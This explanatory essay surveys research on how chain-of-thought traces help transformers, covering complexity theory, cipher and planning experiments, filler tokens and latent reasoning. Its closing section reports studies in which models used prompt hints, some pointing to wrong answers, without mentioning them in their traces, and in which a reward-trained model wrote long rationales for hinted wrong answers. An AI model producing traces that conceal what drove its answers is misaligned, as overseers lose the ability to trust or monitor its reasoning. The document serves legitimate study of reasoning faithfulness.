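Their construction needs only a fixed number of bits per number, with vectors whose length grows as the logarithm of the input length so that every position gets a distinct label. But those labels encode the circuit's wiring and must change with the input length, so strictly the construction is a different program for each length, not one explicit procedure. Merrill and Sabharwal's network comes closer because it uses the same weights for every length and only its precision has to grow.

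### How much a longer trace adds

Merrill and Sabharwal's results depend on how the trace length grows with the input length n. The token counts below omit constant factors.

| Trace length | Tokens for an input of 1,000 | What the model can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | about 10 | Only problems in L |
| Linear | 1,000 | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, and some harder problems |
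| Polynomial | for example, 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems in P |

They derive the entries from two relations. If t is the number of trace tokens and CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with them, then

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems that a Turing machine can solve within the given number of steps or memory cells. The second relation leaves out logarithmic factors. The left side of the first relation comes from the simulation, which uses one token for each machine step.

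The other limits come from having an ordinary computer simulate the model. The computer can store the tokens written so far, work out the next one from scratch in a small working memory, and wipe that memory before continuing, so it needs little more space than the trace itself. Each pass compares its position with all earlier ones, so the total time grows as the square of the text length. If t is a polynomial, so is its square, and the limits therefore meet at P.

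Li and colleagues proved the stronger result that a trace of logarithmic length leaves the model inside TC⁰, or inside AC⁰ if its numbers have a fixed number of bits. There are few enough possible traces of this length that a circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the network would have produced. For example, ten tokens that are each 0 or 1 can form only 1,024 different traces. Checking them all adds gates but only a fixed amount of depth. Merrill and Sabharwal also found no concrete problem on which a logarithmic trace would help.

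Transformers can solve harder problems when they write more tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal show that about n² tokens are enough to decide whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. The transformer imitates a depth-first search, which follows each path until it ends and then backs up to the last unexplored turn. They concede that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical. Under the limits in the table, an input of 1,000 allows a trace of roughly a million tokens, while OpenAI's guide gives tens of thousands as the upper end for its reasoning models.

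Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, earlier applied the same kind of reasoning to problems closer to school mathematics. Using circuit complexity, they showed that transformers that answer at once probably cannot solve a problem in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division matters, but that transformers that write a trace can. They also considered linear equations and dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by filling in a table of smaller ones. Dynamic programming fits the first view well because the trace can hold the table.

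The constructions simplify attention. Merrill and Sabharwal assume a version that weights the best-matching positions equally and ignores the rest, and they slightly change the standard layer normalisation. Real models use softmax, which gives every position at least a little weight. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) have since shown, in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, that transformers with softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine if the trace is long enough. Their proof uses constructions that keep working as inputs get longer, but for arbitrary inputs the network needs an encoding of how far apart tokens are.

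The assumption about precision matters more. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, studied the original transformer design with fixed floating-point precision and no position information. They proved that if such a network never stops generating output, it eventually repeats a loop in which each token appears at most once. The network can tell whether an input has exactly five a's, but not whether it has more a's than b's. Current language models have a different design and use position information, so this result does not apply to them directly. But it shows how much a transformer's computing power can depend on precision and position information.

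### Small networks with and without the steps

Li and colleagues tested their theory on four problems for which they could generate unlimited examples. The first was composing rearrangements of five objects. The second was iterated squaring, in which the network repeatedly squares a number and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime. Starting from 3 with the prime 11, the series runs 3, 9, 4, 5. Cryptographers rely on the assumption that, under certain conditions, no number of parallel processors can speed this up much. The third problem was finding the output of a randomly generated circuit, which is as hard as any problem in P. The fourth, adding a list of numbers and giving the remainder, is in TC⁰ and served as an easy comparison.

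For each problem and input length, they trained small transformers from scratch for a million steps on fresh examples. Some networks learned to give only the answer. Others learned to write the intermediate results first, such as the combined rearrangement after each new item. Because writing these results might help merely by supplying more information during training, a third group learned to predict the same results while reading the question, but could not read its predictions back.

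On the rearrangements, networks without a trace got about 20% right in most settings, no better than guessing one of five objects, and only networks with a trace did well. On iterated squaring with numbers below 1,000, a single-layer network was enough if it wrote the steps. Training with a trace beat both other kinds of training on all three hard problems, and the gap was largest in networks with few layers. Li and colleagues counted a problem as solved with a trace only if every token of the trace was right, so these networks did not get an easier test.

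This is good evidence for the first view because the control group saw the same intermediate results in training but could not use them as input, and it did much worse. The iterated squaring test is weaker evidence because, as Li and colleagues note, their numbers do not meet the exact conditions for the cryptographers' assumption.

More recent results also support this view. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports on small transformers trained to compose elements of finite groups, a family of problems that includes the five-object puzzle. With a trace, they reached perfect accuracy at every input length, whether or not the training included reinforcement learning. When the researchers erased the trace, accuracy fell to chance. Open-weight reasoning models given the same problem in words also fell to baseline accuracy without their trace, and a trace of limited length helped them less as the input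 grew.

However, in the easy comparison in Li and colleagues' experiments, the networks with a trace did much better on long inputs, even though a fixed number of layers can add numbers and give the remainder. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Bavandpour, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also notes that in practice transformers need a trace for parity and multiplication, although both problems are in TC⁰. The theorems cannot explain these gains. Small steps may be easier to learn than one large one, which would help a model that learns heuristics as much as one that learns a procedure.

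### The shortest trace that works

If the written steps carry out the computation, a harder problem should need more of them, and theorists have tried to prove how many. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a task in which the model follows k links through a string of letters. Take the string b a e b c a b e b d e a. The last letter is a. The previous a is followed by b, so the first link leads to that b. The b before that one is followed by c, so the second link leads to c, which is the answer for two links.

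Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer needs at least k trace tokens for this task, one for each link, unless its size grows at least in proportion to N/k⁶. Here N is the length of the string, and size is vector length times attention heads times bits per number. The sixth power makes the bound weak at realistic lengths. With ten links and a string of a million letters, N/k⁶ is 1, so almost any network is large enough that the bound does not apply.

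The same paper also gives a reason for caution about the first view, because a deep enough network can follow links without writing out the steps. Sanford and colleagues constructed a transformer that follows k links with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, or six layers for 16 links. When they trained small transformers, each extra layer roughly doubled the number of links a network could follow, from up to 4 with four layers to 8 with five and 16 with six. The attention patterns inside these networks resembled the steps of the construction. So a one-layer network would have to write 16 tokens for a task that a six-layer network can do without writing anything. How much of the work a large model must do in its trace therefore depends on its opaque serial depth, which is how long a chain it can carry out without readable text.

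Others have extended the bounds. Bavandpour and colleagues proved, up to logarithmic factors, how many trace tokens a range of standard problems require for transformers in which attention picks only the best-matching positions. In the abstract model of attention used in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), most of the problems considered need either a single step or a number of tokens that grows at least in proportion to the input. Following links falls between these extremes, because the number of steps can be set by choosing the number of links.

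These bounds make the first view testable in principle. If a network has too few layers for a problem and its trace is shorter than the minimum, it cannot be running a procedure that is correct at all lengths, so its right answers must come from memory or shortcuts. But the proofs cover only simple networks or idealised attention, and nobody has worked out the minimum trace for a real reasoning model on a real question.

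### From possible weights to trained models

The theorems about what a trace makes possible prove that, for every problem in P, there are weights with which a transformer solves it by writing out the states of a machine. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that this does not directly imply that a transformer can learn to use its steps well. Their results on what a transformer cannot do, however, also apply to trained transformers, because no training method can find weights that don't exist.

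The experiments only partly close this gap. Li and colleagues' networks learned to run a procedure, but the researchers had designed the trace, chosen what each token recorded, and trained on perfect examples. A reasoning model learns first from a large amount of ordinary text, then from rewards given mainly for right answers. The theorems don't guarantee that it will learn to write a trace that records the state the next step needs.

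Even if training does produce such a trace, the text need not be readable. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the tokens are codes for machine states, and only someone who knows the code can follow them. *Ceiling of a Task* states that a trace can contain the serial work without being faithful or readable by people. Bubeck's claim goes further than anything the theorists have proved, because reasoning like a human would also require the steps to mean what they appear to mean. The text he offered as evidence was the rewritten summary of the unit distance trace, and a summary cannot show whether the original tokens carried the state from one step to the next. The proof is strong evidence that the model can solve hard problems, but it does not show how the model solved them.

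The theorems also require every step to be right. In the five-object puzzle, the copying rule must work for every row and every swap, including combinations that never came up in training.

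## The second view: written steps chain learned heuristics

On the second view, trained models do not meet that condition. A model writes a step because similar text came next in its training data, and the step is right if the problem is close enough to ones the model has seen. Every step involves a choice as well as an operation. To simplify 3/(9 − (5 + 1)), a model has to pick the innermost bracket, work out that 5 + 1 is 6, and copy the rest of the expression unchanged. Someone who knows the rule about brackets picks correctly however long the expression is, but a model that picks by resemblance to past examples can do every sum correctly and still pick the wrong bracket.

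Most of the experiments behind this view tested models from 2022 to 2024, which wrote out steps because of a prompt or some extra training. These experiments are weaker evidence about reasoning models, which learn from long traces they generate themselves.

### Pieces of a multiplication

In 2023, GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tried to explain such failures by drawing each problem as a computation graph, which records every value a method produces and the earlier values it depends on. For 7 × 49, the graph starts with the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, which splits into a 3 to write down and a 6 to carry. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the 6 gives 34, and joining 34 to the 3 gives 343.

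An explicit procedure works through this graph one operation at a time. Dziri and colleagues proposed that models instead match parts of the graph to parts from their training data and write down the results that went with them. They called this "linearized subgraph matching" because a model receives each graph as a line of text. For example, the working for 27 × 49 contains all the steps for 7 × 49, so a model trained on the first problem could complete the second from memory.

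To test the idea, they trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. The pattern was the same when they trained it on written-out steps. Networks sometimes learn a general rule long after they have mastered their training examples, so the team kept training well past that point, spending about $50,000 without written steps and $40,000 with them. GPT-3 still failed on larger problems.

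The team then took each value that a model had written and counted how often the complete computation behind it appeared in the training data. These counts were much higher for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. On four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size the model had not trained on, 82.3% of its correct answers followed at least one mistake in the steps. Dziri and colleagues suspect that it had memorized the answers to common multiplications better than the steps that lead to them. They could not see the activations, so they could show only a correlation between what the training data contained and what the model got right.

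Their paper also includes a mathematical argument about errors, which is less specific to this view. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong, c the chance that a later step happens to put the error right, and sₙ the chance of being right after n steps. Then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) · sₙ₋₁ + c

If ε is 1% and c is zero, the chance of being right after 100 steps is at most 37%. But this applies to anything that makes mistakes at a steady rate, including a person doing long division, so it does not favour heuristics over a procedure. The upper bound also depends on c being small. If a model that checks its work had a c of 5%, the bound would never drop below 83%, however long the trace.

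### Facts that appear side by side

If a model only completes patterns, it isn't obvious why writing steps should help it. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, explain the benefit by the way training text is organised. A document usually covers a few closely related things. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but a page on a country rarely mentions the climate of its capital. A model asked for the climate of France's capital may do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris, because its training text links France to Paris and Paris to its climate.

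The same holds for probabilities. Suppose some reports mention rain in the hills together with the level of a river, and others mention the river together with a road that floods, but none mentions the rain and the road. Call rain A, a high river B and a closed road C. If rain affects the road only through the river, then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) · P(B | A)

where the sum covers both a high river and a normal one. Say that after rain the river is high 90% of the time, and that the road closes 80% of the time when the river is high and 10% of the time when it isn't. The chance of a closed road after rain is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 73%. A model that has never seen rain and the road together can't learn this number directly, and it tends to fall back on how often the road is closed in general. If it writes down the state of the river first, it needs only two associations that it has already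 learned.

Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for chains of variables and tested it by training small transformers on ten artificial worlds. Each world had 100 yes-or-no variables, and each training sample showed only a neighbourhood of variables that influence one another. For pairs that never appeared together in training, the models' estimates were much more accurate if they wrote out other variables first. The variables the models chose worked about as well as an ideal set, while irrelevant ones did not help. For pairs that had appeared together, direct answers were almost perfect. When the samples showed nearly every variable at once, written steps made little difference.

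All these tests used a network with the same number of layers and changed only the training data. So a trace can raise accuracy for a reason unrelated to the limit on dependent operations in one pass. However, these were very simple worlds, and nobody can measure as precisely which facts appear together in a commercial model's training data.

Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, apply the same idea to worked examples in a prompt. They treat a trace as a Markov chain, a series of states in which each depends only on the one before. Their hypothetical model only counts which state follows which in the examples and picks the most frequent successor. An example without steps contains only the start and the end, while an example with ten steps contains ten transitions. If all ten follow the same rule, the number of examples the model needs falls roughly in proportion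 to the number of steps. This saving disappears if every step follows a different rule.

Written steps also help the counter when the data are noisy. If there are two possible states and a rule gives the right next state 60% of the time, the right state leads by 20 percentage points after one step, 4 after two and 0.8 after three. A counter that sees only the two ends of a three-step problem has to detect the 0.8-point lead. The number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, so it would need about 625 times as many as it would to detect the 20-point lead in a single step.

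Wang and colleagues' result makes large gains on arithmetic harder to interpret. Arithmetic repeats one rule at every step, and even a model that only counts transitions between states gains most from written steps on tasks like this. Written steps should therefore help a lot whether the model has learned a procedure or only which state usually comes next.

### Decoding a shift cipher

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) uses shift ciphers to separate these possibilities. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. With a shift of three, CAT becomes FDW, and decoding moves each letter three places back. The method is the same for every shift and every word, so a model that follows it should decode every word correctly. But internet text contains far more examples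 of some shifts than of others. People use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide puzzle answers and spoilers on forums, and tutorials often use shifts of 1 and 3.

The team encoded seven-letter words with every shift from 1 to 25 and asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B to decode them. Some were ordinary words, such as "mariner", and others were nonsense, such as "xcbrouw". Without written steps, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. When the prompt showed it how to decode one letter per line, it averaged 32%. Three things affected its accuracy, and the other two models showed similar trends.

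The first factor was how likely the answer was as text. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most common words and 26% of the least likely strings. The second was how common the shift was. Accuracy peaked at 13, although this is the hardest shift if letters can move in either direction. The third was how many places a letter has to move. Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12, then recovered towards 25, because moving 25 places back is the same as moving one place forward. For a shift of n, the effective distance is the smaller of n and 26 − n.

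The team also compared the letters GPT-4 wrote in its steps with its final answer. Each row of the table covers 100 words.

| Words and shift | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words, shift 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Common words, shift 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Unlikely strings, shift 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
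| Unlikely strings, shift 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

After the steps, GPT-4 only had to join seven letters together, but it often gave a different word from the one it had spelled out. This helped when the right answer was a common word. For example, after decoding S, T, A, Z, it might answer STAY. On unlikely strings, it could give a wrong answer after correct steps. Prabhakar and colleagues think that for a shift of 13, GPT-4 may also have learned from forum posts to go directly from the coded word to the answer, which would explain why it so often answered correctly there after wrong steps.

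This is the best evidence for the second view, because an explicit procedure would join the letters in the same way whether or not they made a word. The written letters still mattered. When the team told GPT-4 to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell to about what it was without written steps. Mistakes in the worked example made little difference. The model seems to have learned a layout from the example and to have already had whatever knowledge of decoding it used.

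Prabhakar and colleagues describe GPT-4's behaviour as a mixture of memorization and "noisy reasoning", by which they mean a real procedure whose small operations sometimes fail. Memorization alone would not explain why accuracy depends on the distance a letter has to move, or why it recovers at shifts such as 25. The mistakes also look like those of a procedure. When a letter had to move 20 places back, which is the same as 6 forward, GPT-4 often moved it 6 back instead.

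The reply is somewhat persuasive, but the evidence for it is more about the forward pass than the written steps. GPT-4 wrote one line per letter whatever the shift, so it made the 5 or 12 small moves inside the network before writing each letter. The same curve would appear if the network had learned rules for moving a letter by one place and could combine them only a few times before making mistakes.

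### Choosing the wrong next step

The cipher has an obvious next step, decoding the next letter. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) studied tasks in which the model also has to decide what to do next. Their main example was Blocksworld, a standard test for planning programs that involves rearranging blocks into given stacks. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the listed order.

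Stechly and colleagues wrote prompts with worked examples of two or three blocks and tested them on stacks of up to 20. Without examples, GPT-4 solved 3.8% of the 261 problems. A prompt that explained in general terms what makes a plan valid raised this only to 6.9%, while a prompt written for this exact kind of problem raised it to 59.3%. Accuracy dropped sharply with every prompt as the stacks grew. They concluded that the models were matching the pattern of the examples and had not learned the method.

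Some of their figures don't support the claim that a prompt has to be narrow to work. One prompt taught a method for any Blocksworld problem: take every stack apart, then build the new ones. With it, GPT-4 solved 51.3% of the single-stack problems, not far below its score with the narrow prompt, and Claude 3 Opus solved 37.1%, compared with 24.5% with the narrow prompt. The drop with larger stacks is more convincing, because the method doesn't change as the stack grows.

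The same team tested whether the errors came from individual steps. They made up long expressions, such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)), in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Such problems can involve only 118 different operations, and all five models tested got every one right. The models still failed on long expressions, even when a prompt showed them how to work through one, so the errors came from finding the next operation or copying the rest of the expression. Similarly, when GPT-4 Turbo used a trace to join the last letters of a long list of words, it found the right letters but gave them in the wrong order or number.

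*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) describes a similar split in logical proofs. Larger models wrote fewer invalid steps, whether or not the steps were useful for the proof. A model may therefore improve at carrying out steps without improving as much at choosing them.

### Approximate retrieval

The best-known name for this view is approximate retrieval, the term Kambhampati (2024) uses in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*. A database returns a stored record exactly, but he argues that a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word from everything it has trained on. He suggested testing this on planning problems by making retrieval harder, for instance by giving familiar actions arbitrary names. The logic of the problem stays the same, so a model that really plans should do as well as before.

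Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, extend the account to reasoning models. Reinforcement learning mostly rewards right answers and does not require valid steps, so they describe it as compiling an outside checker's verdicts into the model's parameters. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that this is why reasoning models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. He thinks a model can absorb enough examples of what steps look like to assemble a plausible result, but probably does not learn the underlying algorithm most of the time. He also thinks that training limits how many steps a model can follow, and that models failed on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in the tests Apple's researchers reported in 2025 because they reached that limit.

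Recent work supports the idea that traces help models remember things. Gekhman and Herzig (2026), in *Thinking to recall*, found that a trace helps models recall simple facts that need no step-by-step solution. This happens because writing down related facts makes the right one easier to recall, and because models use the extra tokens for computation the text does not show. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) reports that leading models reproduce memorized measurements of molecules more often when they reason for longer. The researchers found significant signs of this in 89 cases at the main settings, but in only 47 of 264 at the lowest reasoning setting. They have not established why.

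But models also do more than retrieve. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) reports that both contribute to the answers of reasoning models, and that reasoning tends to dominate in larger models, in mathematics and logic, and after reinforcement learning. Kambhampati's account has the most to explain under these conditions. The unit distance problem was an open question, so the training data can't have contained a proof to retrieve. Kambhampati can answer that the model assembled the proof from familiar pieces. That is possible, but his account does not explain how the model chose pieces that fit together from the many available at each point in a long proof. He himself describes what models do as somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, and closer to pattern matching.

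### How far heuristics can go

Some people in online discussions of AI safety accept that every step is a heuristic but are more optimistic. They think enough heuristics and a long enough chain would produce general reasoning. A trace lets the model apply its heuristics again to its own results. For example, one rule turns a D into a C and another turns a C into a B, so together they decode shifts that neither can decode alone. In principle, even a linear predictor, a far simpler model than a transformer, can carry out any algorithm if it writes enough intermediate steps.

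How general such a chain would be depends on which cases its heuristics cover. Twenty-six rules for moving a letter by one place, plus a reliable way to count the moves, can decode every shift cipher. Together they are an explicit procedure, as a complete table of digit sums can be in long addition. Similarly, once Wang and colleagues' counter has found the right successor for every state, its trace follows a procedure, although it only counted. Optimists expect models to learn the missing rules as they improve. Others doubt this, because a chain of fixed if-then patterns can resemble a method devised for the problem without being one.

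Both views predict that accuracy falls as traces get longer if steps sometimes fail, so that pattern does not decide between them. If a trace runs a procedure, two problems with the same number of equally simple steps should be equally hard whatever words they contain, whereas if it chains heuristics, familiar content should make a problem easier. The second view also predicts that a trace will help on questions that need hardly any sequential computation, provided that the relevant facts rarely appear together in the training data. It also predicts that some failures will remain after a model has mastered every operation, because the model still has to choose among them.

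GPT-4's results on ciphers support the prediction about familiar content, but only for letters. Prabhakar and colleagues also gave it the same task with sequences of numbers instead of words, and it was nearly perfect. When they had it turn letters into numbers, do the arithmetic in writing and turn the results back into letters, it did better than with letters alone, but the peak at 13 remained. The model may therefore follow something close to a procedure in one notation and rely on familiar patterns in another.

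## The third view: the text is not where the reasoning happens

The first two views disagree about how a model gets from one written step to the next, but both assume that the content of the steps matters. On the third view, the content matters little. Writing the steps helps because it gives the model more forward passes and more positions to compute at, or because it makes an answer easier to recall, so someone who reads the steps as an argument learns little about where the answer came from.

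Kambhampati and colleagues illustrate this with an "aha" in one of R1's traces, which DeepSeek presented as a sudden insight. They argue that when a person says "aha", something has changed in their mind, whereas the model's forward pass after the "aha" differs from the one before it only by one extra token in the input. They accept that traces raise accuracy and that it is worth studying how. But they see little evidence that the question and the trace together lead to the answer by steps a reader could check.

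### Dots in place of steps

One way to separate the effect of a trace's content from that of the extra computation it allows is to replace its words with meaningless filler tokens, such as dots. If accuracy still rises, the content can't be the reason. Dots did not improve accuracy in the models that Wei and colleagues prompted in 2022. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) asked whether a transformer could learn to use them.

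In the main task, the model sees a list of items, each made of a few digits, and has to say whether any three of them add up to zero in every place, keeping only the last digit of each sum. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three items (1, 7 and 2) add up to 10, and so do their second digits (0, 3 and 7). A written trace lists the sum of every pair: 11, 74, 28, 83, 37, 90. The model then only has to find a third item that brings one of these sums to zero. Here 27 does that for 83, the sum of 10 and 73.

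Each pair's sum is independent of the others, so a network with enough positions can compute them all at once. In the method Pfau and colleagues describe, each dot handles one pair. In one layer, the dot's position attends to two items and adds them. In the next, it searches for a third item that completes the sum. The position that gives the answer then checks whether any dot found one.

They trained a small transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters. On lists of 12 items, it got 100% right with dots and 66% without, which is close to guessing, even though the version without dots trained for five times as many steps. On lists of six items, it did not need the dots. In a second task, the model counted pairs that add up to zero, but a shift disguised the digits, and the text revealed the shift only at the end. The best runs scored 93.6% with dots, 95.1% with a readable trace and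 78.7% with neither.

The networks did not learn to use dots this way on their own. Half of their training examples contained dots, and the other half had the pair sums written out. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 items stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. They also tried written traces in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones, as a person's might. Eight of nine networks trained on these gained nothing from dots.

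Dots can hide parallel work but not a long series of dependent steps, because a dot carries no result back to the first layer. In the puzzle with five objects, a thousand dots would give a network more room to merge swaps in parallel, but no extra rounds of merging. If the number of dots grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, a transformer with filler tokens can solve only problems in TC⁰, the same limit as without a trace. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* adds that, under its idealised version of attention, the number of dots would have to grow faster than that even for parity, which is in TC⁰. A readable trace for parity only has to grow in proportion to the input.

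### Filler in large models

Pfau and colleagues thought the large models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported that newer commercial models did benefit, without any special training. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) then tested 13 recent models, using the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. On problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0%, while several other models gained nothing. The gains are small compared with those from written steps on the same problems, and some may not come from extra computation. In one test on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, filler still helped when the team blocked its positions from attending to any earlier text, so those positions cannot have been processing the question.

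Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, and from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" The team translated the activations at each filler position into the tokens they most resembled. When a question asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, the first number appeared early in the row of dots, the second appeared later, and their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

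To check whether the model used these values, the team copied the activations at the filler positions from one question into another. The model then gave the first question's answer to the second question 13% of the time, and that answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of tokens. So at least some of the computation happens at positions where a reader sees only dots.

The same study also gives a reason to think that written steps work differently from dots. It compared answers to 500 systems of equations given at once, after 25 dots, and after written steps. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order as when the model answered at once, from lower layers to higher ones, but were spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it, so the model could compute one value at a time.

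### Search records for the wrong maze

Kambhampati's group tested whether the content of a trace matters by training models on traces unrelated to the question. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, the model wrote a record of A* search, a standard method that explores the most promising squares first. Each entry gives a square, its distance from the start and its estimated distance to the goal, so a program can check the whole record.

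One group of models learned from correct records. A second group learned from shuffled records, so each maze came with a record of the search through a different one, followed by the correct path. A third group learned to write only the path. Each model trained on 500,000 mazes.

| What the model learned to write before the path | Correct paths | After reinforcement learning | Valid records among correct answers, before reinforcement learning |
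|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | not tested | none written |
| Record for the same maze | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.7% |
| Record for a different maze | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% |

The models trained on irrelevant records never wrote a valid one, yet they did slightly better than those trained on correct records. They also did better on some kinds of maze not seen in training. As the team shuffled a larger share of the records, accuracy first fell and then recovered. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that training records need to be consistent, but not correct. They report largely similar results when they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model.

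This is the strongest evidence for the third view, because an irrelevant record contains no information about where the walls of the model's own maze are. It rules out the idea that traces raise accuracy only by teaching the procedure they show. A natural guess is that the irrelevant tokens give the model extra room to compute, as with dots, but the accuracy figures don't show what those tokens do. The models also wrote the path as a series of moves and read them back one at a time, so they still had some readable state, even if the path alone was not enough.

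The result is also weak evidence of what a model does when its training traces are correct. Nearly all the right answers from models trained on correct traces came with a valid trace, at least on mazes like the ones they had trained on. The link weakened on harder problems. In a separate run, the team trained a model on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of its correct paths came with a valid trace, compared with 51.8% on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports the same pattern for models trained on synthetic school mathematics. Invalid traces accompanied 0.5% of correct answers on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% with 20 and 31.6% with 23.

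In models that had trained on cave-like mazes with correct records, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on such mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Kambhampati's account predicts this, since the reward depended on the path and not on the record.

### Passing vectors instead of words

If the words matter so little, a model might do without them. In Coconut (Hao et al., 2024), the network uses its final vector directly as the input at the next position instead of turning it into a token. A looped transformer goes further and feeds the vectors at all positions back through the same layers, which is called recurrent depth. Both are forms of latent thought, in which a model reasons in vectors that nobody can read as text. Like a written token, these vectors return to the first layer, but they keep far more information.

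Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, represent each calculation as a graph of operations. A written trace can record one result per token, so it needs about one token per operation, or seven to add eight numbers. Latent thought can hold many results in its vectors at once, so if the network is large enough, it needs only one iteration per round of parallel operations, or three for the same sum.

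For yes-or-no problems they prove a sharper result. Let TCᵏ be the problems that circuits with majority gates can solve when the depth grows as (log n)ᵏ, where n is the input length. Then, with numbers stored at logarithmic precision,

Latent[(log n)ᵏ iterations] = TCᵏ

CoT[(log n)ᵏ tokens] ⊆ TCᵏ⁻¹

The second line builds on Li and colleagues' proof that a trace of logarithmic length adds nothing beyond TC⁰. For k = 2, a trace of log² n tokens splits into log n blocks of log n tokens each. A circuit of fixed depth can compute each block, so the whole trace needs a depth of only about log n. If TCᵏ is larger than TCᵏ⁻¹, as theorists believe but have not proved, latent thought can solve more problems than a text trace can in the same number of steps.

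Written traces, in contrast, can do better at estimating how many solutions a problem has when there are too many to count. Software usually picks each token partly at random, so a trace can run many random trials and average the results. Latent thought, as Xu and Sato define it, involves no random choice until the model writes part of its answer. They assume that some counting problems can be approximated quickly with randomness but not without it. On that assumption, no latent-thought model with a polynomial number of iterations can match a written trace on all such problems.

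The experiments fit the theory. A looped transformer composed 64 group elements perfectly after six loops, while a network with a written trace needed 32 tokens. On arithmetic expressions, four loops gave 99.4% accuracy and 64 tokens gave 82.5%. But a loop takes more computation than a token because it recomputes every position. The theorems also allow a different and larger network for each input length.

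So long chains of dependent steps don't require words, only some way to send results back to the first layer. An ordinary reasoning model does this through its written tokens, so latent reasoning is weak evidence that those tokens don't contribute.

### Hints missing from the trace

Other evidence comes from testing whether a trace mentions what influenced the answer. In April 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which it asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt. Some of the hints pointed to a wrong option. One hint said that a Stanford professor had indicated an answer. Another put an answer in what looked like the question's metadata, and a third told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, then gave it an answer.

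When a model had used the hint, the researchers then checked whether its trace mentioned it. Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the class of hints that included the unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

In another test, the researchers rewarded a model during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to do so in over 99% of cases but, in most test settings, mentioned the hint in under 2% of them. In one example, a question about what increases the risk of cancer, the model wrote a long argument for the hinted wrong option in its trace.

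The percentages depend on how researchers measure them. *Lie to Me*, a 2026 replication, found that R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the responses the hint had influenced. The likely reasons for the gap are that the replication's hints were more explicit, the version of R1 may have changed, and the model that judged the traces used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Even so, about a quarter of the influenced responses did not acknowledge the hint.

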